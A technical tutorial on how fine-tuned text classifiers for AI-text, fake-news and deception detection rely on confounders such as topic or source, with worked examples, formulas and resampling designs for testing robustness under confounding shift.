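# Testing fine-tuned text classifiers when the link between label and confounder changes

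## The label, the confounder and the kinds of shift

An authenticity classifier is a program that predicts whether a text is genuine, which can mean, for example, that a person wrote it or that a news report is true. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, a neural network already trained on a very large amount of text, and training it further on examples labeled with the correct answer. The genuine and fake examples tend to differ in other ways too. They may come from different publishers, cover different topics or differ in length. A classifier that has learned only one of these differences can still score almost perfectly on new texts from the same collection. To check for this, researchers change how strongly the difference correlates with the label and measure how well the classifier then performs.

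Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a detector on a collection of academic peer reviews, some written by people and some by language models. It detected 99.9% of the machine-written reviews in a further sample from the same collection, while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. They then tested it on MAGE, a benchmark that mixes ten kinds of writing and the output of 27 language models, where it detected 3.4% of the machine-written texts at the same 1% false-alarm rate. When given one machine-written and one human text from MAGE, it rated the machine-written one as more likely to be machine-written 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found for a widely used corpus that fake-news classifiers can fail in the same way.

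The peer-review detector may have learned how language models write peer reviews, which need not resemble how they write anything else, or it may have learned some by-product of how the compilers assembled the collection. Performance does not always collapse when the texts change. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a detector built on the same base model, RoBERTa, still ranked such pairs correctly 96.6% of the time after a move from one corpus to another. A fall in performance, or the lack of one, means little unless we know what changed between the two sets of texts.

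The problem arises in at least three tasks. Authorship detection separates human from machine-written text. Fake-news detection separates true reports from false ones, though a dataset's compilers may label articles by publisher instead of checking each one. In the corpus that Verma audited, all the true articles came from a single news agency, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Deception detection separates statements that their writers believe from statements that they don't, so a true statement can still be deceptive. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, give the example of someone who does not believe that the Earth revolves around the Sun but writes that it does in order to appear informed.

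Every text in these tasks has an authenticity label. The intended property is what the compilers want the label to record (authorship, truth or sincerity). In a given dataset, other things may predict the label just as well.

### From language model to classifier

RoBERTa's developers first trained it to predict words they had masked in ordinary text. Fine-tuning turns such a model into a classifier with a further, much shorter round of training. The model already converts a text into vectors (long lists of numbers), and one of these vectors represents the whole text. The developer adds a small layer, the classification head, which multiplies this vector by a set of weights and returns one number per class. A fixed formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

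Each training text then yields a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. The penalty is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. After every small batch of texts, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Shen and colleagues let all the weights change, both those of the head and those of RoBERTa itself, which has 125 or 355 million depending on the model size. The labels are the procedure's only information about authorship or truth, so relying on any feature of the text that helps to predict them lowers the loss.

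The classifier gives each new text a score, such as a 0.83 probability that a machine wrote it. Someone must separately choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. The machine-learning library scikit-learn uses 0.5 by default, but according to its page *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, this does not suit most uses. A doctor screening for tumours wants a lower threshold to avoid missing any patients who have one, while a university that may accuse students of cheating wants a higher one to avoid false accusations.

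*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) measures the trade-off between wrongly flagging human text and missing generated text. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector fine-tuned for Kazakh wrongly flagged 9.5% of human passages. Resetting the threshold using other human-written passages lowered that to 1.3%. The detector scored passages from one text generator, KazLLM, the same as before, but at the new threshold it caught only 9 of the 27, down from 21.

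Performance measures differ in how much they depend on such choices. By convention, the positive class is the one the detector looks for (machine-written, fake or deceptive text). A true positive (TP) is a positive text the detector flags, a false negative (FN) is one it misses, and a false positive (FP) is a genuine text it flags. The class share is the proportion of positive texts in the data. The formulas here are the standard ones in scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*.

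| Measure | Definition | Depends on the threshold? | Depends on the class share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly | Yes | Yes, unless the error rate is the same in both classes |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are in fact positive: TP / (TP + FP) | Yes | Yes |
| Recall | Share of positive texts that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) | Yes | No |
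| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R): 2PR / (P + R) | Yes | Yes |
| ROC-AUC | Probability that a random positive text scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance | No | No |
| Average precision | Precision averaged over all thresholds, each weighted by the recall gained at that step; random scores give a value equal to the class share | No | Yes |

The last column matters because precision and F1 depend on the proportion of each class. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written texts and 10% of human ones. Among 500 texts of each kind, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so its precision is 0.90. Among 100 machine-written and 900 human texts, it flags 90 correctly and 90 wrongly, so precision drops to 0.50 and F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.64. The detector is no worse at telling the two kinds apart, and its ROC-AUC does not change.

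### Confounder and joint distribution

A confounder is a factor that affects the text and is associated with the label. In the usual notation, X is the text, Y the label and Z the confounder.

Text length can be a confounder. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) examined an Urdu news corpus in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A classifier fine-tuned on this corpus labelled 99.7% of a second corpus fake, although half of those articles were real. In the second corpus, both fake and real articles were roughly 165 words long, and Haroon attributes the failure to length.

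Language quality is a less obvious possible confounder. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 documents before and after professional editing, so topic, content and author stay the same within each pair. Editing still raised the scores of some AI-text detectors and lowered those of others. In deception research, the source of the text can be the confounder. Velutharambath and colleagues note that some review corpora take their truthful reviews from genuine sources but commission the deceptive ones.

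A table of counts shows exactly how the label and the confounder are related. For example, a training set and a test set for authorship detection might each contain 1,000 texts on two topics.

| | Training: medicine | Training: finance | Test: medicine | Test: finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Human-written | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |

Each combination of label and topic is a cell. Dividing the four training counts by 1,000 gives the joint distribution of label and confounder, written P(Y,Z). For example, 0.4 of the training texts are machine-written and about medicine, and 0.1 are machine-written and about finance. In both the training and test sets, half the texts are machine-written and half are about medicine. Only the link between label and topic is reversed. Among medical texts, the machine-written share is 0.8 in training and 0.2 in the test.

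A rule that goes by topic alone and flags every medical text as machine-written is right for 80% of the training texts and 20% of the test texts. A detector that recognised machine authorship equally well in both topics would be equally accurate on both sets. Actual classifiers can use both topic and authorship, and may perform anywhere between these two cases.

### Confounding shift

The change from the left half of that table to the right half is a confounding shift. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, define it as a difference between training and test data in P(Y|Z), the probability of the label Y given a confounder Z that influences both the text and the label.

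Their example is a classifier that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. Because of how the data was collected, 90% of the women in the training set smoke and 50% of the men. Training therefore gives positive weight to words that women use more often. These words help predict smoking as long as new users show the same pattern. But if only 10% of the women among the new users smoke, with the men still at 50%, the same words push the prediction the wrong way.

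The example also needlessly changes the overall share of smokers. With equal numbers of women and men, that share drops from 70% to 30%, so part of any fall in precision or F1 would come from having fewer smokers. Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, avoid this by making the two labels equally common, and the two confounder values equally common, in both the training and test sets. The medicine and finance counts have the same design.

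Landeiro and Culotta give two reasons to expect such shifts in practice. Labelled training sets are often small, so a link between label and confounder can arise by chance. The link can also change over time. For example, a topic that indicates support for one political camp this year may indicate opposition to it later.

A third cause is a change in how texts reach the dataset. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study the case where the confounder is a text's source, or provenance, and call a change in P(Y|Z) there a provenance shift. In their hypothetical example, a classifier looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site selects its training notes so that many contain such mentions, but later sends notes from its everyday work. Mentions become much rarer in its notes, while the wording that identifies the site stays the same. A classifier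 that uses this wording will overestimate how often that site's notes mention substance abuse.

### Neighbouring kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the mix of texts, P(X), changes, while the probability of the label given the text, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, users of an authorship detector might start to submit mostly short passages. This would not change who wrote any given passage, but it could raise the detector's error rate. The Kazakh detector in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* wrongly flagged 21.7% of 50-word human passages at the 0.5 threshold, more than double its overall rate.

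Label shift is a change only in how common each class is. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define it as a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays constant. Their example comes from medicine, where a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. In authorship detection, label shift occurs when a detector trained on equal numbers of human and machine-written essays is used in a course where one essay in twenty is machine-written, and the essays of each kind are just like those in training.

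Concept shift changes which label counts as correct. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) discusses articles that a person writes and a language model lightly polishes. One dataset may label such an article human-written and another machine-written. FAID, a benchmark of academic writing that Shen and colleagues use, has a separate class for mixed texts.

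Confounding shift is easy to confuse with concept shift because it can also change P(Y|X). If a short medical text does not make clear who wrote it, the best guess about its author differs between the two halves of the table. The guess differs because the cells have changed size, while the labelling rule has stayed the same.

Terminology varies across the literature. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which is concept shift in the terms above. Tan and colleagues define label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) unchanged. Lipton's definition instead holds P(X|Y) constant, so by Bayes' rule a change in P(Y) normally changes P(Y|X) as well.

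An unseen domain is one that is absent from the training data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, distinguishes tests on unseen domains from tests where the training and test domains overlap and only their proportions differ. On FAID, RoBERTa sorted texts into human, machine and mixed with 93.7% accuracy in the familiar domain and 72.7% in an unseen one. Its accuracy fell only slightly, to 92.7%, on text from an unseen generator. Confounding shift can occur even if the classifier met every topic and source in training, as long as the test combines them with the label differently.

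Switching from one dataset to another usually brings several of these changes at once. Hupkes and colleagues note that a new text domain often changes P(Y|X) as well as P(X). When Verma split the fake-news corpus by topic, the share of fake articles also fell, from 46.1% in the ordinary test set to 11.9%. Verma's second corpus, LIAR, differs even more from the training data. Its political statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the training articles, and its labels come from a six-step truthfulness scale that Verma had to divide in two between "barely true" and "half true". On MAGE, the peer-review detector was also tested on new genres and new generators together, so nobody can attribute its drop in performance to either one from that result, let alone to a changed link between the label and a single confounder.

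## Why fine-tuning rewards the use of a confounder

Fine-tuning is a form of empirical risk minimisation, which means lowering the average loss on the training texts. If using a confounder lowers that loss, then using it is the correct solution to the training problem, and it stays correct until the link between the confounder and the label changes.

### An example with two cues

In the training texts from the previous section, the machine-written share is 0.8 in medicine and 0.2 in finance. Let Y = 1 stand for machine-written and Z = 1 for medical. Suppose a detector can extract only two cues from a text. The content cue comes from the writing style and gives the correct label 70% of the time in either topic. The topic cue comes from the vocabulary and gives the correct topic 95% of the time. Among texts with the same label, the two cues are independent.

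The topic cue also predicts authorship. In the training set, 80% of texts are typical, meaning either machine-written and medical or human-written and financial. A detector that treats medical vocabulary as a sign of machine authorship is right when it identifies the topic of a typical text or mistakes the topic of an untypical one. It is therefore right on 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 of the texts. This makes the topic cue a better predictor of authorship than the content cue, even though it contains no information about the author beyond the topic.

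The best way to combine the cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.85 for content and 1.21 for topic. The value is positive if the cue indicates a machine and negative if it indicates a human. When both cues indicate a machine, the sum is 2.06, or a probability of 0.89. When topic indicates a machine and content indicates a human, the sum is 0.36, or a probability of 0.59. The sum always has the same sign as the topic cue, so at a threshold of 0.5 the best possible detector gives the same answers as one that uses only topic.

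The following table shows what happens to 1,000 texts when the association disappears or reverses.

| | As in training | No association | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1\|Z=1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both cues right | 539 | 350 | 161 |
| Only topic right | 231 | 150 | 69 |
| Only content right | 161 | 350 | 539 |
| Both cues wrong | 69 | 150 | 231 |
| Accuracy of the best detector in training | 77% | 50% | 23% |
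| Accuracy of content alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The detector behaves the same way in all three columns. It flags 95% of medical texts and 5% of financial ones, whoever wrote them, so it correctly classifies 95% of typical texts and 5% of untypical ones. Only the sizes of the cells change, with typical texts making up 80% of the training data and 20% of the reversed data.

Training minimises cross-entropy loss rather than the number of errors, and using the confounder also lowers this loss. The lowest average loss is 0.61 with content alone, 0.54 with topic alone and 0.48 with both. On reversed data, the loss of the detector that uses both cues rises to 1.04, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every text a probability of 0.5.

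If P(Y=1|Z=1) is p and P(Y=1|Z=0) is 1 − p, the topic cue is right with probability 0.05 + 0.9p. This exceeds the content cue's 0.7 once p passes about 0.72, and the detector then follows topic instead of content whenever the two conflict. Just below that point, the detector is right 70% of the time on any of these test sets. Just above it, accuracy is still about 70% on data like the training data, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the difference, but accuracy drops to about 30% on reversed data. The change is abrupt because each cue here has only two values. Cues in real text vary in strength, so the dependence on topic should grow more gradually.

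### Which factor breaks

Tan and colleagues derive a general formula for this effect. Let W stand for features of the text that depend on its source or topic but not on its label, such as medical vocabulary. By the law of total probability, P(Y|W) is the sum over all values z of P(Y|Z=z, W) × P(Z=z|W). Once the topic is known, W provides no further information about the label, so the first factor simplifies:

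P(Y|W) = Σ P(Y|Z=z) × P(Z=z|W), summed over z

In the example, a text with medical vocabulary has the label with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. In each product, the first factor is how common the label is in a topic, and the second is the probability that the text belongs to that topic, given its vocabulary. After the reversal, the probability of the label is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. Only the first factors have changed, because a text with medical vocabulary is still medical 95% of the time, provided that the two topics remain equally common.

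A model that recognises topics better can therefore lose more accuracy after the reversal. If the topic cue always identified the topic correctly, accuracy would fall by 60 percentage points instead of 54. Neural networks can be very good at this kind of recognition. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which networks learned to tell which dataset an image came from.

Social scientists know a similar effect from regression, where they call it omitted-variable bias. Suppose that an outcome y depends on x and z, and that z in turn goes together with x:

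y = β0 + β1x + β2z + error

z = δ0 + δ1x + error

Landeiro and Culotta substitute the second equation into the first to show that an analyst who leaves out z will estimate the coefficient of x as β1 + β2δ1 instead of β1. The bias, β2δ1, is the product of the confounder's association with the outcome and its association with x.

The topic cue fits this pattern if x is 1 for medical vocabulary and 0 for financial vocabulary. Then β1 is zero, β2 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and δ1 is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The estimated coefficient is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, all of it bias. It equals the difference between the probabilities of machine authorship for the two values of the cue, 0.77 and 0.23. The estimate would mislead an analyst who wanted to know the cue's own effect on authorship, which is zero. For prediction, 0.54 is the right coefficient until the reversal changes β2 to −0.6, after which the coefficient should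 be −0.54.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same idea to language models. A variable can be missing because it lies outside the text, such as a trait of the writer, or because the model's numerical representation of the text has lost it. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how far such variables can distort an estimate of performance on new data. This limit is also a product, and its factors include how much of the model's loss the missing variables explain and how much of the difference between the old and new data they explain. Nobody can calculate these quantities without the missing variables, so Lin and colleagues choose plausible values by comparing them with variables they can observe.

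Using a confounder is not always harmful. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) try to explain why ordinary training on all available variables often matches or beats methods designed to rely only on stable relationships. In one of their simulations, y rises with x within each environment, but a regression on x alone across all environments gives the opposite trend, because a hidden confounder differs between them. Adding a variable that carries information about the confounder improved predictions in new environments.

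This result is consistent with the two-cue example. Reddy and colleagues change how common each value of the confounder is, but keep the distribution of everything else given the confounder the same. In the example, that would mean more medical texts, with machines still writing 80% of them. The topic rule classifies 77% of the texts in each topic correctly, so it would remain more accurate than content whatever the mix of topics. It fails only when P(Y|Z) changes.

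### Empty cells

Only the 200 untypical texts distinguish authorship from topic in the training data. If the 100 human-written medical texts among them were missing, two different rules could fit the remaining texts equally well. For simplicity, assume that both rules recognise author and topic without error. The first flags every machine-written text. The second flags every medical text, and flags financial texts only if a machine wrote them. Both give the same answer for every remaining training text, so they have the same loss and would tie on any other objective computed from those answers. Collecting a million more texts from the three remaining combinations of author and topic would not change this. However, the second rule would misclassify every human-written medical text, while the first would classify them all correctly.

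If both untypical cells are empty, a rule that uses only topic also classifies every training example correctly. The fake-news corpus that Verma audited has the same problem with publisher, since its true articles all come from a single source. Training on that corpus alone cannot establish whether a classifier should classify by truth or by publisher. Which one it uses then depends on something other than the labels, such as which features the network learns most easily.

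Filling the cells may not be enough either if nobody has recorded the confounder. Developers can then try to find features whose relation to the label is the same across several separately collected datasets, or environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this works. In its model, the intended features determine the label up to random noise, while the spurious features equal the label times a constant, plus noise. If the constant is the same in every environment, the spurious relation looks as stable as the intended one, so no amount of data reveals which features are which.

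Experiments by Zhou and colleagues support this. In one, the algorithm had to pick out the intended features from a larger set of artificial ones. Only 20% of its picks were correct when the training environments barely differed, about the same as random choice, but all were correct when the environments differed clearly. Another experiment used images of handwritten digits whose colour was linked to the label. Ordinary training reached 54% accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images when the link was equally strong in all training environments, and 76% when its strength varied widely between them. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to find stable relationships, improved from 61% to 84%.

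Sufficient variation still doesn't guarantee success in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the intended features from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm could. Their proof assumes that a related search problem is hard.

### What happens during training

A few hundred steps of fine-tuning may not reach the optimum, so Tan and colleagues tracked how models changed during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, on six tasks, each with two labels and two confounder values. In three tasks the confounder was the source of the text. In the other three it was the patient's sex, the genre, or whether a comment mentioned Black people. The ratio P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0), called alpha, was about 1/4 in training. It is 4 in the two-cue example, so the association in these tasks was about as strong but in the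 opposite direction. They saved each model ten times during training and tested these checkpoints on data with the same association (in-distribution) and on data with the association reversed (out-of-distribution). The next section explains how they drew these test sets.

In the tasks with source as the confounder, in-distribution performance was high from early in training. Out-of-distribution performance rose slowly or declined, and did not approach in-distribution performance at any checkpoint. Even choosing the checkpoint by its score on the reversed data would therefore not have produced a robust model. The gap also lasted throughout training in the other three tasks.

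These curves show worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. The groups are probably the values of the confounder rather than the four cells, since changing only the sizes of the cells should not change accuracy within a cell. On reversed data, the finished models reached 83% at detecting drug abuse in clinical notes and 51% in each of two hate-speech tasks. They scored 37% and 28% in two tasks that predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die in hospital, and 36% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Mentions of drug abuse may be easier to recognise in a note than signs that a patient will die, in which case the confounder would help less in detecting drug abuse.

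A weaker association can be enough to make a model rely on the confounder. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT to predict whether readers had found a product review helpful (Y), with the reviewer's sentiment as the confounder (Z). In training, P(Y=1|Z=1) was 0.3, which is as strong as 0.7 in the other direction. Once this probability reached 0.8 in the test data, the model did worse than chance.

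Image classifiers can come to rely less on a shortcut as they train. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour quickly, but the digit's shape later became dominant. More training should bring a classifier closer to the optimum for its training data, which reduces its dependence on a confounder if the intended cue is the better predictor. In the two-cue example the intended cue is the worse predictor, so more training would only make the detector follow topic more consistently.

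A network can learn a shortcut instead of the intended cue even when the intended cue predicts the label perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small neural network trained on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs are equal or different. Neither input alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in nearly all cases. They prove that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, learns this simpler input first, and that the network's growing reliance on it then suppresses learning of the true rule. The trained network is almost always right when the shortcut matches the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't, even though it saw enough examples to learn the true rule had there been no shortcut.

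The proof requires the share of exceptions to approach zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule as well but keeps the shortcut.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a different mechanism. Its linear model also has access to both a shortcut and a feature that always predicts the label correctly. The model uses the shortcut for the examples where it works and memorises the rest. Its training loss is close to zero, so stopping training too early does not explain the result. The paper's explanation is that ordinary training tends to favour, among all the rules that fit the data, the one that leaves the widest margin between the classes. A shortcut with large numerical values can widen the margin with only a small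 weight.

The two analyses show that a classifier can depend on a confounder more than the training data justify, so a large drop in performance on reversed data does not prove that the intended cue was weak. Neither analysis covers pretrained language models, which already have many useful features before fine-tuning.

### Counterfactual invariance

A classifier is free of this dependence only if its answer would stay the same if the confounder alone were different. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance. They write X(z) for the text that would exist if the confounder Z had the value z and everything else were the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. In the running example, a detector should give a medical text the same score as the text its author would have written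 about finance.

Nobody can observe that second text, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences they can check in ordinary data. In authorship detection, the prediction must be independent of Z given Y. This means the detector should flag the same share of machine-written texts in medicine as in finance, and the same should hold for human-written texts. The content rule passes this test because it flags 70% of machine-written texts and 30% of human-written texts in both topics. The topic rule fails because it flags 95% of machine-written medical texts and 5% of machine-written financial texts.

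If a classifier's predictions do not depend on Z given Y, confounding shift (a change in P(Y|Z)) does not change its average loss, as long as the overall class share and the kind of text within each cell stay the same. The average loss is the sum over the four cells of the cell's share, P(Y,Z), times the average loss within that cell. When predictions do not depend on Z given Y, the loss within a cell depends only on its label, so the two cells with the same label can be merged and their shares replaced by P(Y). Tan and colleagues give a proof along these lines.

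Meeting the condition does not make a classifier counterfactually invariant. If a detector flags 70% of machine-written texts in each of two topics, changing every text's topic could leave all its answers the same, or could change many of them while the rate stays at 70%. Given only the two rates, anywhere from 40% to 100% of the texts could keep their answer. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that for classifiers with two possible answers, independence conditions by themselves set no lower limit on this share. These individual changes hardly matter for average accuracy under confounding shift, but they matter to a writer who wants to know whether the detector would have judged the same work differently on another topic.

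Full invariance may also be unattainable. Fawkes and Evans show that if all variables are discrete and the confounder affects every one of them, then in almost all causal models the only invariant classifier makes the same prediction for every text. Topic may well affect nearly every word of a text.

Empty cells are also a problem here, because without human-written medical texts, for example, nobody can compare how often human texts are flagged in the two topics. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier is also the safest choice against the worst possible shift, but one condition of the proof is that every value of the confounder occurs with more than one label.

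The right condition also depends on whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label. In authorship and deception detection, the label affects the text, because who is writing and whether they mean to deceive are settled before the text exists. If annotators read an article and then rate its truthfulness, the text affects the label. The results of Veitch and colleagues cover three cases.

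| Direction of causation | Why label and confounder go together | What must hold for the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The label affects the text | A hidden common cause, or selection of texts | Independent of Z given Y |
| The text affects the label | A hidden common cause, without selection | Independent of Z overall |
| The text affects the label | Selection of texts, without a hidden common cause | Independent of Z given Y, if the association is purely spurious |

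In a set of reviews, a hidden common cause might be the type of product. People who buy books may write more positive reviews and also be quicker to mark other people's reviews as helpful. Selection occurs if, for example, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and among horror films only the excellent ones have that many. "Purely spurious" means that the parts of the text affected by the confounder give no further information about the label once the confounder and the rest of the text are known.

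A model usually can't satisfy both conditions. Even a perfect authorship detector would flag 80% of the medical texts and 20% of the financial ones in the training data, because those are the shares that are machine-written. Its predictions would be independent of topic given the label but not overall, so requiring overall independence would penalise correct predictions. Veitch and colleagues found that a similar mistake had the opposite of its intended effect. When they trained a model with a penalty for violating overall independence on reviews where the label affected the text, its predictions became more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

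## Setting the shift by resampling one dataset

Inspecting a fine-tuned model does not reveal which cues it uses, but researchers can test this by resampling one dataset with a known confounder. They draw a training set in which label and confounder are correlated, then test sets in which the correlation is stronger, weaker or reversed. The texts and their labels stay the same, and only the number of texts with each combination of label and confounder changes. A consistent difference in accuracy between the test sets must therefore come from the changed link between label and confounder.

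### The procedure

1. Record the value of the confounder Z for every text.
2. Fix the class share P(Y) and the share of each confounder value P(Z), usually at one half, and keep both the same in training and test.
3. Divide the texts into a training pool and a test pool, with all texts by one author on the same side.
4. Choose an alpha for training and draw a training set that has it.
5. Draw test sets over a range of alphas that includes the training alpha and its reciprocal, which reverses the association.
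6. Repeat with several random seeds, and then with the training association reversed.

Fixing the class share keeps label shift out of the comparison. Keeping each author's texts in one subset matters because a classifier may otherwise recognise the person instead of the intended property. Tan and colleagues do this for their subjects, and Landeiro and Culotta do it for members of the US Congress, whose party they predict from tweets. Several seeds are necessary because when a cell contains few texts, the score depends partly on which of them end up in the test set.

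When both shares are one half, alpha determines the size of every cell. P(Y=1|Z=1) is then alpha / (1 + alpha), written p below, and P(Y=1|Z=0) is 1 − p. An alpha of 4 gives 0.8 and 0.2, as in the medicine and finance example. The table shows how many texts must come from each cell for a training set of 2,000 and two test sets of 500.

| Cell | Share of the set | Training, alpha 4 | Test, alpha 4 | Test, alpha 1/4 | Texts needed |
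|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, medicine | p/2 | 800 | 200 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Human-written, medicine | (1 − p)/2 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| Machine-written, finance | (1 − p)/2 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| Human-written, finance | p/2 | 800 | 200 | 50 | 1,000 |

The two test sets can share texts, because the model trains on neither. Each cell therefore needs enough texts to cover its training count plus the larger of its two test counts. If the dataset had only 100 human-written medical texts instead of 400, every number in the table would have to shrink to a quarter. That would leave 500 training texts and 125 per test set, however many texts the other cells contained.

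In practice, this limit can exclude about half of a dataset. One of the datasets that Tan and colleagues use is SHAC, a collection of clinical notes from the University of Washington Medical Center and from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Only 371 of the 1,877 MIMIC notes mention drug abuse. Tan and colleagues put 60% of the notes they use into training, 20% into a validation set for choosing settings, and 20% into testing, with a training alpha of about 1/4 and test alphas from 1/10 to 10. The MIMIC notes that mention drug abuse then make up 10% of the training and validation sets and up to 45% of a test set. At that maximum, they make up about 17.1% of all the notes in use, so 371 of them are enough for an experiment of about 2,170 notes. Tan and colleagues report using 2,162 of the 4,405 notes in SHAC.

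The same calculation explains the size of their hate-speech experiment. It combines 41,144 texts, mostly written by annotators for the dataset, with 10,703 sentences from a white supremacist forum. Only 1,196 of the forum sentences count as hate speech, which limits the experiment to about 7,000 texts. The reported size is 6,996, which leaves more than 85% of the data unused.

The strength of the association depends on the two shares as well as on alpha. Suppose there are equal numbers of medical and financial texts. If 80% of the medical texts and 20% of the financial ones are machine-written, alpha is 4 and the correlation between label and topic is 0.6. With 4% and 1%, alpha is still 4, but the correlation is only about 0.1. Studies with different class shares can therefore report the same alpha for very different shifts.

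### From a bias parameter to a toolkit

Landeiro and Culotta first described the problem in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016). In one setting, correcting for the confounder raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. Their 2018 paper describes the sampling design in detail. One of its datasets contains tweets from 6,000 users, split evenly among the four combinations of city (New York or Los Angeles) and gender. The classifier predicts city (Y), and gender (Z) is the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta sampled without replacement, varied P(Y=1|Z=1) from 0.1 to 0.9 in both the training and test sets, and averaged the results over five splits for each pair of training and test values.

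They measured the shift as the difference between the label-confounder correlation in training and in test. With both shares at one half, that correlation is 2p − 1, so the largest shift in their design, from p = 0.9 to p = 0.1, changes it by 1.6. Moving from an alpha of 4 to 1/4 changes it by 1.2.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced alpha in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. They applied the design to SHAC, with the hospital source as the confounder. Their training sets had 2,000 notes and their test sets 500. In training, half of the Washington notes and a fifth of the MIMIC notes mentioned drug abuse, giving an alpha of 0.4. They raised the test alpha from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.05 and also varied the share of MIMIC notes. They dropped the combinations for which they had too few notes, leaving 1,287 settings.

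However, equal steps in alpha cover the two directions of association unevenly. Alphas of 10 and 1/10 are equally strong associations in opposite directions when both shares are one half, but there are nine times as many steps between 1 and 10 as between 0 and 1. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, therefore spaced the test alphas evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. They also trained in both directions, at alphas of 0.33 and 3.

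Ding (2024), in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, presents the simulation as a general framework and gives a training alpha of 5 with a test alpha of 0.2 as an example of a severe shift. Tan and colleagues implemented the design as software in 2026. The user specifies the joint distribution of label and confounder for the training and test sets, and the software then searches for the largest samples the available texts allow.

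### Accuracy as an average over four cells

Because resampling changes only the sizes of the cells, a trained classifier has one fixed accuracy in each cell, apart from sampling error. Like the average loss, its accuracy on a whole test set is an average of the four cell values, weighted by the cell shares:

accuracy = Σ P(Y=y, Z=z) × accuracy in cell (y, z), summed over the four cells

With both shares at one half, this simplifies further. Let T be the mean accuracy in the two typical cells, where label and confounder are paired as in most of the training set, and U the mean accuracy in the two untypical ones. For a training alpha above 1,

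accuracy = p × T + (1 − p) × U

Suppose a detector is right on 97% of machine-written medical texts, 50% of human-written medical texts, 60% of machine-written financial texts and 93% of human-written financial texts. T is then 95% and U is 55%. The following table gives its accuracy at five test alphas.

| Test alpha | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
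| All texts | 91.4% | 87.0% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| Medicine | 92.7% | 87.6% | 73.5% | 59.4% | 54.3% |
| Finance | 90.0% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 66.6% | 63.0% |
| Worse topic | 90.0% | 86.4% | 73.5% | 59.4% | 54.3% |
| Worst cell | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

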